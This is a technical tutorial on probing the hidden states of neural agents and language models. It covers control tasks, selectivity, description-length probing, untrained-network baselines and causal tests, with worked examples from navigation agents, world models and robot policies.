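The same family can have very different capacities depending on how the researcher fits it. Ridge regression, for example, adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ on large weights to the squared error. The standard measure of how many free parameters remain is

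$$\mathrm{df}(\lambda) = \sum_{j=1}^{512} \frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2 + \lambda},$$

where $s_j^2$ is the total squared variation of the training states along their $j$th principal direction. A direction counts as almost one parameter if its variation is far above $\lambda$ and as almost none if it is far below. If 20 directions have a variation of $100\lambda$ and the other 492 have $0.01\lambda$, the probe has about 25 effective parameters instead of 512. It will also miss a property that the controller encodes in one of the weak directions.

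Since $s_j^2$ is a sum over training rows, a fixed $\lambda$ regularizes less as rows are added. If the researcher records ten times as many rows from the same episodes, the effective number of parameters in this example rises from 25 to about 65, although she has hardly any new information. She should choose $\lambda$ again whenever the number of rows changes, holding out whole episodes or environments for validation.

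Hidden layer size and weight decay, a similar penalty on the weights, limit the capacity of MLPs. More independent training examples make accidental fits less likely, but they also give a large probe more cases to memorize. A high score on familiar mazes could come from either a general rule or many memorized special cases.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how well a probe can learn such a list. In part-of-speech tagging, the probe assigns one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun", to each word in a sentence. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. "Dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every training and test sentence. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so guessing a common tag works about equally well on both tasks.

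The control task gives each word an arbitrary tag and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs. A plain shuffle would give "dog" different tags in different places, leaving the probe nothing to learn. Grammar doesn't help with the control task, but a probe can score well by recognising each word from its representation and memorising its tag. The highest accuracy it can reach is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

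Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In Hewitt and Liang's results for the first layer of ELMo, selectivity varies a lot between probes with nearly the same accuracy on the real task.

| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
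| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The rank-10 linear probe has to compress the representation to ten numbers before choosing among the 45 tags. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its score by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 on the control task. Smaller training sets also raised selectivity for tagging, which suggests that the probes need fewer examples to learn real tags than random ones. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, switches off random units during training. It did not reliably raise selectivity, and it lowered that of an MLP with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4.

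A probe with low selectivity could have memorised its answers, but it may not have. This uncertainty hardly matters for tagging, because the linear probe does almost as well as the MLP with far less capacity to memorise. It matters more for a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. There, an MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and a bilinear probe, which multiplies the representations of two words together, scored 89.0%. The MLP's selectivity was −0.7, since it did slightly better on the random version of the task. Its 3.3-point lead might come from information that the bilinear probe cannot decode or from memorising, and we cannot tell which from selectivity alone.

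The control score also depends on the representation. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe's real accuracy was slightly lower, at 96.6%, but its control accuracy dropped to about 65%, so its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Control accuracy probably dropped because individual words are harder to recognise at that layer.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) raised this dependence as an objection in *Probing via Prompting*. They compared ordinary probes with a method that learns a prefix of 200 artificial input vectors, which steer a frozen GPT-2 language model to output the tag directly. The prefix method had the lowest selectivity, at 19.8, against 24.4 for an MLP and 40.8 for a logistic probe. Yet on a GPT-2 with random weights, it tagged only 13.1% of words correctly, while the MLP reached 47.9% and always giving the most common tag would score 12.6%. By that comparison, the prefix method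 learned the least by itself.

To explain the contradiction, they also ran the control task on the random network. The MLP's control accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7%, and the prefix method's fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. If control accuracy measured only the probe's own ability to memorise, changing the network would not have affected it. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing probes on the same representation. A difference in selectivity between two controllers may only mean that one makes situations easier to recognise.

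### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes altogether. They define probing as estimating the mutual information $I(T;R)$ between a label $T$ and a representation $R$. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound,

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty in the label when the representation is unknown, which is 1 bit for a balanced yes-or-no label. $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's cross-entropy, the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gives to the correct label. If a probe for a balanced label has a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits, the representation contains at least 0.4 bits about the label. A better probe with a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits raises the lower bound to 0.7 bits.

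On this view, the best-performing probe is always the right choice, however large it is. In the compass example, the linear probe gives a bound of 0 bits and the MLP gives a bound of 1 bit. The correct value is 1 bit because the two units determine the label. Pimentel and colleagues reject Hewitt and Liang's distinction between decoding a representation and learning the task, arguing that a probe can learn the task from a representation only if the representation contains the information. They also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which they consider part of knowing a language.

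But the same reasoning undermines probing as a way to study networks. A representation never contains more information than its input, and it contains as much if the network gives every input a different representation. A perfect probe would then measure how well sentences determine their tags, whatever network produced the representations. For a recurrent controller, it would measure how well the history of observations determines the label. Pimentel and colleagues set aside the finite precision of real hidden states, which can cause a controller to lose some of its history. Even so, a very strong probe may reveal more about the environment than about the controller.

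Mutual information also depends on the set of episodes. In the eight mazes where the goal's side never changes, a hidden state that identifies the maze contains the full 1 bit about that side, even if that state would not help predict the side in a ninth maze. To claim that the agent represents goals in general, a researcher needs to penalise such memorisation, whatever role memorisation plays in language.

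The experiments show how far real probes are from perfect ones. Pimentel and colleagues measured how much more BERT, a contextual language model, reveals about parts of speech than fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. For every estimate, they trained 50 MLPs and kept the one that did best on validation data. BERT's estimate was higher in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower, although in theory BERT contains at least as much information as a function of the word alone. The probes had therefore not extracted everything from the available training data.

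Pimentel and colleagues suggest that future work should define how easily a probe can extract information. Many researchers used simple probes for a similar reason, since later layers can more readily use information in a simple format.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers a measure of this kind. In its setup, Alice has the representations and the labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because she can use short codes for labels to which the probe assigns high probability. But Bob also needs the probe, so the bits needed to convey it count toward the message's length.

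Their online code conveys the probe without sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, random seed and training procedure, and divide the $n$ examples into blocks ending at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to encode the next. They retrain on everything sent so far after each block. The total length is

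$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $x$ stands for the representations, $y$ for the labels and $p_{\theta_i}$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples.

Suppose the maze researcher has 1,600 episodes with one balanced label each and ends her blocks at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 episodes. The first block takes 100 bits. If the successive probes use 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits per label, the remaining blocks take 80, 100, 120 and 160 bits, for a total of 560. On another controller's hidden states, the probes might use 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 bits per label. The final probe is equally good, but the total is 820 bits because the probes required more examples to find the pattern. Sending all the labels without a probe would take 1,600 bits.

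Voita and Titov applied the code to Hewitt and Liang's tagging tasks, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's first layer, the MLP was 97.5% accurate for real tags and 91.9% for random ones. The code lengths were much further apart, at 96 and 515 kilobits. On the layer below, which represents words without their context, the MLP was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), so selectivity was negative. The code for the real tags was still shorter, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random tags.

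They also tried a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and it gave similar results (85 and 470 kilobits on the first layer). The online code is easier to adopt because it uses an ordinary probe trained on growing subsets of the data. They found that code lengths were more stable than accuracies across ten settings of the MLP's depth and width, which reduces the need to tune probe size.

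In a controller study, the order of the data affects the code length. If one block contains step 80 of an episode and the next contains step 81, the probe can encode the second label by recognising the state from step 80, which makes the code misleadingly short. Keeping each episode in one block prevents this. Keeping all episodes from a maze in one block also means that each new maze tests what the probe learned from earlier ones.

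### Building a control task for a controller

A maze agent's observations are continuous and rarely repeat exactly, so there are no word types to label. The researcher has to define recurring situations and assign random labels to them.

1. She divides each of her ten mazes into 25 squares and the agent's heading into four quadrants. Each combination of maze, square and quadrant is one type, which makes 1,000 types.
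2. She draws "left" or "right" at random for each type, with the same frequencies as the real label.
3. She gives every recorded step the label of its type, in training and test episodes alike.
4. She fits each family of probe to these labels, using the same split and tuning procedure as for the real ones.
5. She repeats this with fresh random labels and averages the scores, since one draw may happen to be easy.

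The types should come from the simulator or the observations. Clustering the hidden states would produce types that are easy to separate by construction and would give each controller a different control task.

The control label should also change about as often as the real one. If "the goal is to the left" usually stays true for ten steps but the agent crosses a square in two, the random labels will change too often, making the task harder for reasons unrelated to memorising. Larger squares fix this. For a label that stays constant throughout an episode, the type could be the starting square. Mehrafarin and Konstas's origin control for chains of reasoning similarly used position in the text as the type.

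A control task only works if the types occur in both the training and test data. If the researcher holds out whole mazes, a probe cannot learn the random labels of the new ones, so every probe scores at chance on the control task. Selectivity in new mazes is then just the score on the real task minus chance. She can avoid this by defining types that recur across mazes, such as the pattern of walls around the agent.

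Suppose a linear probe scores 80% on the real label and 58% on the control label in familiar mazes, while an MLP scores 86% and 83%. The MLP's extra six points on the real label could come from memorizing a label for each square and heading. If the MLP keeps the same lead in new mazes, that memorization cannot explain it.

### Reading a linear probe and an MLP together

Reporting both probes is more informative than choosing one. The table assumes that each score has its own shuffled-label baseline.

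| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and MLP both high | A weighted sum of the units is enough to decode the property | Whether the probes decode a nuisance variable |
| Only the MLP high | The representation contains information related to the label | Whether the MLP memorised the answers or computed the property from other quantities |
| Both at chance | These probes cannot decode the property from this amount of data | Whether a different probe, layer or larger data set would succeed |
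| MLP high in familiar environments only | The MLP's mapping is specific to those environments | Whether it memorised them or the controller uses a different code in each |

The compass example produces the second pattern without any memorising. The MLP would also pass a test in new mazes, because the product rule holds everywhere. Unlike a memory with a unit for "left", the agent's memory requires the probe to do the multiplication. The researcher can then say that the memory contains heading and goal direction, and check this by probing for each linearly.

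An MLP probe can represent nearly anything a linear probe can, so it should not do much worse. If it does, it has probably overfitted or trained badly. The same problems could also explain why both probes fail, so the researcher should check that the MLP can decode something she knows is in the hidden state, such as the agent's last action.

### Results from world models and agents

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) compared ridge regression with an MLP with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units on two world models of Atari games, IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS turns each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND generates frames by removing noise step by step. Zhang recorded 10,000 frames per game and decoded the positions of the ball and paddles, as well as the score in Breakout.

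| Best layer, Breakout | Ridge $R^2$ | MLP $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS, ball's horizontal position | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| IRIS, ball's vertical position | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| DIAMOND, ball's horizontal position | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| DIAMOND, ball's vertical position | 0.57 | 0.63 |

For IRIS, the two probes' scores never differed by more than 0.06, which fits the first pattern in the earlier table and supports Zhang's conclusion that IRIS's representation is approximately linear. The largest gap for DIAMOND was 0.10. In Pong, the gaps were 0.03 or less for both models. Zhang calls these differences "selectivity gaps", but they are the MLP's score minus the linear probe's and involve no control task.

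The two probes disagree much more in one of DIAMOND's later layers than they do at their best layers. In that later layer, ridge regression had an $R^2$ of −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, while the MLP reached 0.91. Someone using only linear probes would conclude that the model no longer encodes the ball's position after its middle layer. But the negative score suggests that the ridge probe overfitted, because enough regularisation would raise it to about zero. Zhang used the same penalty, $\lambda = 1$, at every layer, so the gap may partly reflect poor tuning of the linear probe. Zhang also doesn't say whether cross-validation kept each episode's frames in the same fold. If it didn't, near-copies of test frames in the training set could have helped the MLP more than the ridge probe.

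In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, navigate grids given as text. They trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. Each probe took an activation vector and the coordinates $(x, y)$ of one cell, and predicted the cell's type, such as wall, open, agent or goal. An MLP probe was right about 70% of the time and a linear probe 39%. They infer from this difference that the model encodes the grid non-linearly.

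The design of the linear probe weakens that inference. The probe adds separate contributions from the activation and the coordinates, so the activation changes the log-odds of "goal" against "open" by the same amount at every cell in the grid. The probe therefore ranks the cells in the same order in every grid, wherever the goal is. Even if two units held the goal's coordinates exactly, this probe could not use them to mark the right cell. A fairer linear test would predict the goal's coordinates directly from the activation, or fit a separate linear probe for each cell. The MLP can combine the activation with the coordinates, and it placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average. This is good evidence that the activations contain an approximate map, but the comparison does not establish the map's format.

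Arghal and colleagues also varied capacity when they decoded the agent's next ten moves, training transformer decoders with one, two and four layers on 3,000 trajectories. To limit how much the decoders could compute themselves, the researchers had them predict all ten moves at once, so that the prediction of the first move could not inform the second. From activations recorded after reasoning, the two-layer decoder predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time and the one-layer decoder 50.6%, compared with 25% for uniform guessing. The four-layer decoder did worse than the two-layer one. Arghal and colleagues argue that if the decoders were solving the maze themselves, larger ones should have done consistently better.

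That is some evidence against the decoder computing the whole plan itself, but a four-layer decoder may do worse because 3,000 trajectories are too few to train it well. The chance level for longer plans, $0.25^N$ for $N$ moves or about 0.1% for five, is also too low, because agents in grids often move several steps in a straight line. Always predicting the most common five-move sequence would probably do much better than 0.1%, so the best decoder's 7.3% is less impressive than it looks.

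*When Does Reward Teach State?* uses a larger probe to check a negative result. Each task has a hidden automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as symbols arrive. One machine tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent sees every symbol, chooses about half of them, and earns a reward only if the machine ends in an accepting state. The controller is a recurrent network with 128 hidden units, and the probe predicts the machine's current state.

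The study scores each probe by its recovery,

$$\frac{\text{acc} - \text{maj}}{1 - \text{maj}},$$

where acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always naming the most common state. If recovery averaged less than 0.5 over five training runs, the study counted the automaton as a "perception gap". With linear probes, 106 of 153 automata fell into this group.

The negative result is unlikely to be due to the choice of a linear probe, which could miss states that the controllers encode in a nonlinear form. When the study replaced the linear probe with an MLP with one hidden layer, 103 of the 106 gaps remained and no new ones appeared, though a larger MLP might still decode more. Networks of the same type as the controllers could also predict the states almost perfectly when trained directly to do so, which rules out too small a memory as the cause.

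An automaton can count as a perception gap even when the probe does better than chance. For example, if the most common state accounts for 30% of steps and the probe is right 60% of the time, recovery is 0.43, which counts as a gap. The conclusions changed little for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. The choice of episodes mattered somewhat more than the choice of probe. Using the linear probe on the same controllers with random sequences of symbols gave 112 gaps. Ten of these were new, because some agents had kept their automaton in a few easily predicted states.

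## Comparison with untrained controllers and raw observations

Suppose the maze agent sees through a camera, and the label is "the wall ahead is red". The picture already contains that information. The agent's first layer multiplies the pixels by a matrix of weights, and even if those weights are random, a red wall and a grey one produce different activations. A linear probe on the hidden state can therefore beat the shuffled-label baseline and work in new mazes, whether or not training taught the agent anything about colour. Shuffling the labels also breaks their link to the picture, so the baseline cannot show what the controller contributed. To measure that contribution, the researcher has to fit the probe to something other than the trained hidden state and compare the scores.

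### Five baselines

| Input to the probe | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Hidden state of the same architecture with random weights | Did training make the property easier to decode? |
| The current observation | Does decoding the property need a memory at all? |
| A window of past observations and actions | Does the hidden state offer more than the recent past? |
| A random projection of the observation | Would arbitrary features do as well? |
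| Nuisance variables alone | Do elapsed time, task identity or joint positions account for the score? |

Each comparison should use the same episodes, labels, split and tuning procedure as the probe on the trained network. The untrained network therefore receives the trained agent's recorded observations and actions, which makes the baseline stricter. For example, if the trained agent sees the goal and turns towards it, the turn changes its observations, and these in turn affect the untrained network's hidden state.

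A linear probe's low score on raw pixels means little, because even an object's position is not a weighted sum of pixel values. The researcher can also fit a small neural network to the pixels, or use a random projection, which multiplies the observation by a fixed random matrix. The projection can produce as many features as the controller's layer has, so that both probes have the same number of weights. Random projection was by far the strongest simple baseline in Zhang and colleagues' study of robot success.

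Comparison with a probe on a window of recent observations matters most for claims about memory. Suppose a coloured light at step 1 shows the agent which arm of the T-maze holds the goal, then goes out. At step 50, a window of the last 49 steps excludes the light. But an agent that has seen the "left" light may walk closer to the left wall, and a probe on the window can detect that. The agent has then stored the cue in its position, and the hidden state may reflect only that position. A probe on the trained hidden state has to outperform the window probe before its score supports a claim about internal memory.

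Nuisance baselines can easily be too weak. Zhang and colleagues fitted separate linear probes to progress, $t/T$, and time-to-go, $(T-t)/T$, but these two baselines are equivalent because the quantities add up to 1. The joint readings alone reached an $R^2$ of 0.20. A stricter test would give a flexible probe all the nuisance variables together, since a given arm position may be promising in one task and hopeless in another. The matched pairs used by Zhang and colleagues hold task and time step fixed, but not arm position.

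*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) predicts people's brain activity during video games from the hidden states of language models shown the same games. It does not probe a controller, but its method can be applied to one. The regression includes nuisance variables (button presses, game and level identity, and elapsed time) alongside the hidden states, which separates what the hidden states contribute from what those variables explain. The trained models' prediction scores were 6.4 to 6.9 times as high as those of the same architectures with random weights. In the maze study, the researcher would fit one probe to the nuisance variables and another to the nuisance variables plus the hidden state, then report the difference in performance on held-out mazes.

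### What an untrained memory retains

A recurrent network with random weights still remembers. In the simplest case, the hidden state follows $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$, where $x_t$ is the observation and $A$ and $B$ are random matrices. Starting from a blank memory, this gives

$$h_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} A^k B\, x_{t-k}.$$

The sum includes every past observation. If $A$ shrinks vectors by a factor of 0.9 per step, an observation from 20 steps ago contributes 12% of its original size, and one from 50 steps ago 0.5%. Each observation passes through a different matrix $A^k B$, so a linear probe can separate them as long as the hidden state has enough units. With 256 units and observations of eight numbers, the probe could recover up to 32 observations in full if there were no noise. Reservoir computing relies on this, leaving the recurrent weights random and training only a linear readout.

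A probe can therefore decode "the agent turned left three steps ago" from many untrained networks, so beating guessing on such a label is no evidence of a learned memory. How far back this works depends on the initial weights. An LSTM, a common recurrent network, multiplies each memory cell at every step by a "forget gate" between 0 and 1. With small random weights the gate sits near 0.5, so only about 0.1% of an input's contribution remains after ten steps. Some engineers give the gate a starting bias of 1, which raises it to about 0.73 and leaves about 4% after ten steps. An untrained LSTM is thus a demanding baseline for labels about the last few steps, but it is easy to beat on events a hundred steps back. For those older events, a better comparison is the window of raw observations or a random network whose weights make it forget slowly.

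Some labels cannot be decoded from a memory that only retains recent inputs. In the odd-or-even task of *When Does Reward Teach State?*, the label depends on every symbol, so the last ten alone are useless. Agents trained with a weak learning algorithm earned no more reward than random play, and a linear probe on their memory beat the majority rate by only 0.01 to 0.02, although the same type of network can hold the state. These agents were not strictly untrained, but their results show that recurrence alone does not produce a running count. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* reports a similar result for wall layouts. A four-layer probe on an untrained recurrent world model was only marginally better than a constant prediction, which scores 80.8%. With labels like these, the untrained baseline is low, so a trained network's lead over it is easier to interpret.

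### The dead-salmon experiments

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. They had deliberately not corrected for testing thousands of regions at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an equivalent result for neural networks, where a standard analysis finds an explanation in a network with random weights.

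Its first experiment used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. For each layer of BERT, a linear probe classified sentences as positive or negative from the layer's activations, averaged over the words of each sentence, with ten-fold cross-validation. The experiment repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with fresh random weights and ranked the real model's score among theirs, using the same p-value formula as for shuffled labels. Every layer of the real model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The later layers did show an upward trend.

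A probe can classify the sentiment of reviews using a BERT with random weights because the network still gives each word its own vector. The average of these vectors keeps some information about which words the sentence contains, so the probe can learn from the training sentences that the vector for "awful" goes with bad reviews. The words are the raw input here, as the camera image is for the maze agent.

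BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because the test could miss a modest advantage over the random copies. With 1,000 sentences, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the random copies also differ among themselves. Comparing the probe only with guessing would have shown a large effect at every layer, but this experiment gives no reason to attribute any of that effect to training. On parts of speech, with 500 sentences, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack the information, because much of it is already in the word embeddings, the vectors that the network assigns to words before any other processing.

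The third experiment used probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of named places. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network.

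The fall from 0.45 on the embeddings to 0.38 in the untrained network shows that random layers can make a property harder to decode than it was in the input. The untrained network is therefore not enough as the only baseline. A trained layer with an $R^2$ of 0.45 would beat it by 0.07, even though a probe could decode the property equally well from the embeddings. In a controller study, a trained layer can likewise beat an untrained one only because it preserves more of what a probe could already decode from the observation. Detecting this requires a probe on the observation itself.

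Probes on a trained world model may also do no better than probes on an untrained network. *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (Zahorodnii, 2025) trained LSTMs to predict the next distance readings of the bird in the game Flappy Bird. Some of the networks had an extra training term that rewarded making the bird's height, speed and angle linearly decodable. Game features outside that term were easier to decode from these networks than from an untrained one, but networks trained on prediction alone showed no such advantage. This is probably because the distance readings already show where the nearest pipes are, and an untrained network passes that information on.

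### The blind navigation agents

Wijmans and colleagues used an untrained baseline for only some of their claims about blind agents. Their agents receive the goal's coordinates, their own position and heading relative to the start, and their last action. Each agent's memory is the state of a three-layer LSTM, which holds 3,072 numbers. After training in 483 scanned scenes, the agents reached the goal in 95% of episodes in buildings not used in training.

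They fitted the linear collision probe to a million steps from the training scenes and tested it on 20,000 steps from the validation scenes. They compare its 98% accuracy only with the 50% for random guessing, and their appendix describes sampling steps at random without balancing the two classes. If 40% of steps were turns, which do not cause collisions, and one in five forward steps ended in a collision, always answering "no collision" would be 88% accurate.

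The label also depends on very little history. A forward action normally moves the agent 0.25 metres, and a collision shortens the move. The LSTM receives the agent's position at every step, so two successive observations and the last action nearly determine the label, and even an untrained LSTM retains that much. It is less clear whether a linear probe could extract the label, because the expected change in each coordinate depends on the heading. The untrained network's score could lie anywhere between the majority rate and 98%. Wijmans and colleagues take their result as strong evidence that the agent has learned a collision sensor. They may well be right, since ten of the 3,072 units were enough for 96%. But they report neither the untrained network's score nor a probe on the last two observations, so the 98% does not show that training was responsible.

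The map experiment does include the untrained network. A large decoder turned the agent's final memory into a floor plan of free and blocked space, limited to places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. Wijmans and colleagues tested the decoder on 5,000 episodes in scenes new to both it and the agent, and scored the floor plans by intersection over union (IoU). For free space, this is the area both the decoded and true maps mark as free divided by the area either marks as free. The trained network's memory scored 32.5% and the untrained network's scored 12.5%.

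IoU has no fixed chance level, however. If a share $q$ of the area is free and a decoder marks a share $p$ as free at random, its expected score is roughly

$$\frac{pq}{p + q - pq}.$$

If 35% of the area is free ($q = 0.35$), a decoder that marks free space at random has an IoU of 12% when it marks 15% of the area and 32% when it marks 80%. This matters in practice. In an appendix, Wijmans and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents that had a depth camera, and the untrained memory gave a higher IoU than the trained one (42.9% against 40.1%) but a lower balanced accuracy (53.1% against 61.8%). A decoder barely above the 50% chance level for balanced accuracy therefore had a higher IoU than the blind agents' maps. Wijmans and colleagues call the evidence for sighted agents inconclusive. They report only IoU for the blind agents, so part of the 20-point gap could come from how much free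 space each decoder marks.

It is also unclear how much of the floor plan the decoder infers from the path. Any place the agent walked must be free of obstacles, and a decoder that has seen hundreds of buildings can guess that a long straight path lies in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder needs such prior knowledge for places the agent never visited. The memory may therefore hold a record of the route rather than a map. Training the decoder on the list of visited positions alone would show how much of the plan it can predict from the route.

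Their memory-transplant experiment is stronger. They trained a second agent to repeat the journey, starting with the first agent's final memory. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. The second agent was about 13 points less efficient when it started with a blank memory or with the memory of an untrained network moved along the same path. So about 13 of the 22 points come from what the trained memory contains. Part of the rest comes from leaving out the 5% of episodes in which the first agent failed. The controls make this result convincing because an untrained LSTM that had received the same observations was no more useful than an empty one. However, the LSTM's forget gates suggest that this may partly be because an untrained network loses the early part of a long journey.

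A decoder estimated the agent's position 100 steps earlier from its memory with an average error of 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders given the memory from a different episode. This baseline shows how well a decoder can predict from typical journeys, but swapping memories also removes the agent's current position, which is part of the latest observation. Current position helps predict past position, since an agent now ten metres from its start was probably nearer the start 100 steps ago. A probe on the current observation would show how much of the improvement comes from this information.

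### Whether a random network is a fair comparison

An untrained network's activations can differ from a trained network's in scale and geometry, so a probe may do badly on them for reasons unrelated to the information they contain. Differences in scale are easy to remove by standardising each unit and choosing the regularisation strength separately for each network. Differences in geometry are harder to remove. Deep random networks often turn different inputs into nearly parallel vectors, so the differences between inputs lie in directions with little variation, which a regularised probe largely ignores.

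How much this matters depends on the claim. The comparison is fair if the claim is that training made the property accessible to a linear probe, because the untrained network's awkward geometry is part of what training changed. A low linear score is not enough to show that an untrained network would have lost the information, so the researcher should also try a stronger probe on that network. The comparison can also be biased against the trained network. A random network passes on irrelevant detail that training may discard, so a trained network can score lower on a property and still have learned a good deal about the task.

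*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives to full randomisation. One is to reinitialise a single block, which keeps the rest of the network realistic. In the maze agent, the researcher could keep the trained image layers and randomise only the recurrent layer, to test what training that layer added to the information from the image layers. Another is to rotate the representation at random. This doesn't change a ridge probe's results, because rotating the weights in the same way gives the same predictions and penalty. But it helps test claims about individual units, such as the ten collision units in the blind agents. If ten units of the rotated memory did equally well, the original units would not be special.

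Early checkpoints of the same controller have more natural activations than a random network, but they have already learned something. If a probe scores as well on an early checkpoint as on the final controller, this shows only that later training added little. The agent's behaviour also changes during training. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) probes an agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban for concepts that depend on its own behaviour, so it fits and tests each checkpoint's probe on data from that checkpoint. This keeps the labels correct, but a rising score can then reflect easier labels as well as a better representation. When the labels do not depend on the agent's choices, replaying the same episodes through every checkpoint avoids this problem.

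When a robot policy is built on a pretrained model, that model is a natural early checkpoint for comparison. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the same progress probe on $\pi_{0.5}$ and on PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which $\pi_{0.5}$ was built, and the probe did better on $\pi_{0.5}$. They attribute the difference to training on actions. But $\pi_{0.5}$ was also trained on robot images that PaliGemma was not, and separating the two effects would require a version trained on those images without the actions.

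Random networks vary, so the researcher needs to compare the trained network with many of them, just as she needs many label shuffles. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021), one agent's activations were tightly organised before training began, while another's collapsed during training until the network no longer distinguished between its inputs. Even if a probe does better on the trained network than on every random one, the result applies only to that controller. A claim about the training method requires several controllers trained from different seeds.

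## Whether the controller uses what the probe decodes

A probe can decode a property that has no effect on what the controller does. For example, a linear probe can read wall colour from an agent's 256-unit hidden state $h$ even if colour is unrelated to the goal's location. The agent chooses among four moves by computing a score for each, $z = Wh$, where $W$ is a $4 \times 256$ matrix. Let $d$ be the direction in which the hidden states for red and grey walls differ. If $Wd = 0$, adding any multiple of $d$ to $h$ leaves all four scores unchanged. At least 252 independent directions meet this condition, because $W$ has only four rows. In a recurrent agent, $h$ also affects the next hidden state, so later scores stay unchanged only if the recurrent weights don't carry the colour difference into directions that affect the scores.

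To test whether an agent's actions depend on a property, a researcher has to change something and observe what the agent does. Zhang and colleagues used a probe for success to choose better movements for $\pi_{0.5}$, but this shows only that the information is useful to an outside system. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces the distinction between information that can be decoded and information the agent uses to amnesic probing, a 2021 method that removes the information a probe has found and measures the effect on behaviour. The 2021 experiments showed that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the property matters for the task.

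Probe accuracy can overstate or understate how much a model uses the decoded information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used patching, which replaces some of a model's activations during a run, to study image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations for the objects, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer.

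For robot policies, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) distinguishes three properties. Weak decodability means a probe works on new data similar to its training data. Strong decodability means the probe also tracks a deliberate change to the input without retraining. For example, if a probe decodes the height of the object named in the instruction, its output should change from the mug's height to the bowl's when the instruction names the bowl instead of the mug. Steerability means the policy uses the signal to choose its actions, which even strong decodability does not establish.

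### Instructions that robots encode but do not follow

The robotics club ETHRC proposed changing a robot's instruction while keeping everything else the same. *Encoded but Not in Control* did this with four policies, $\pi_{0.5}$, GR00T N1.7, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. The last two also learn to predict how the scene will develop. Each LIBERO-Object scene contains six candidate objects, and the benchmark's instruction names one of them. The paper replaced that name with the name of another object within the robot's reach and recorded which object the robot went for. It repeated the test with real robots.

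| Policy and setting | Went for the instructed object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Every policy went for the instructed object less than 17% of the time, the rate expected from picking one of the six objects at random. Yet linear probes on $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 identified the instructed object almost perfectly, before and after fine-tuning.

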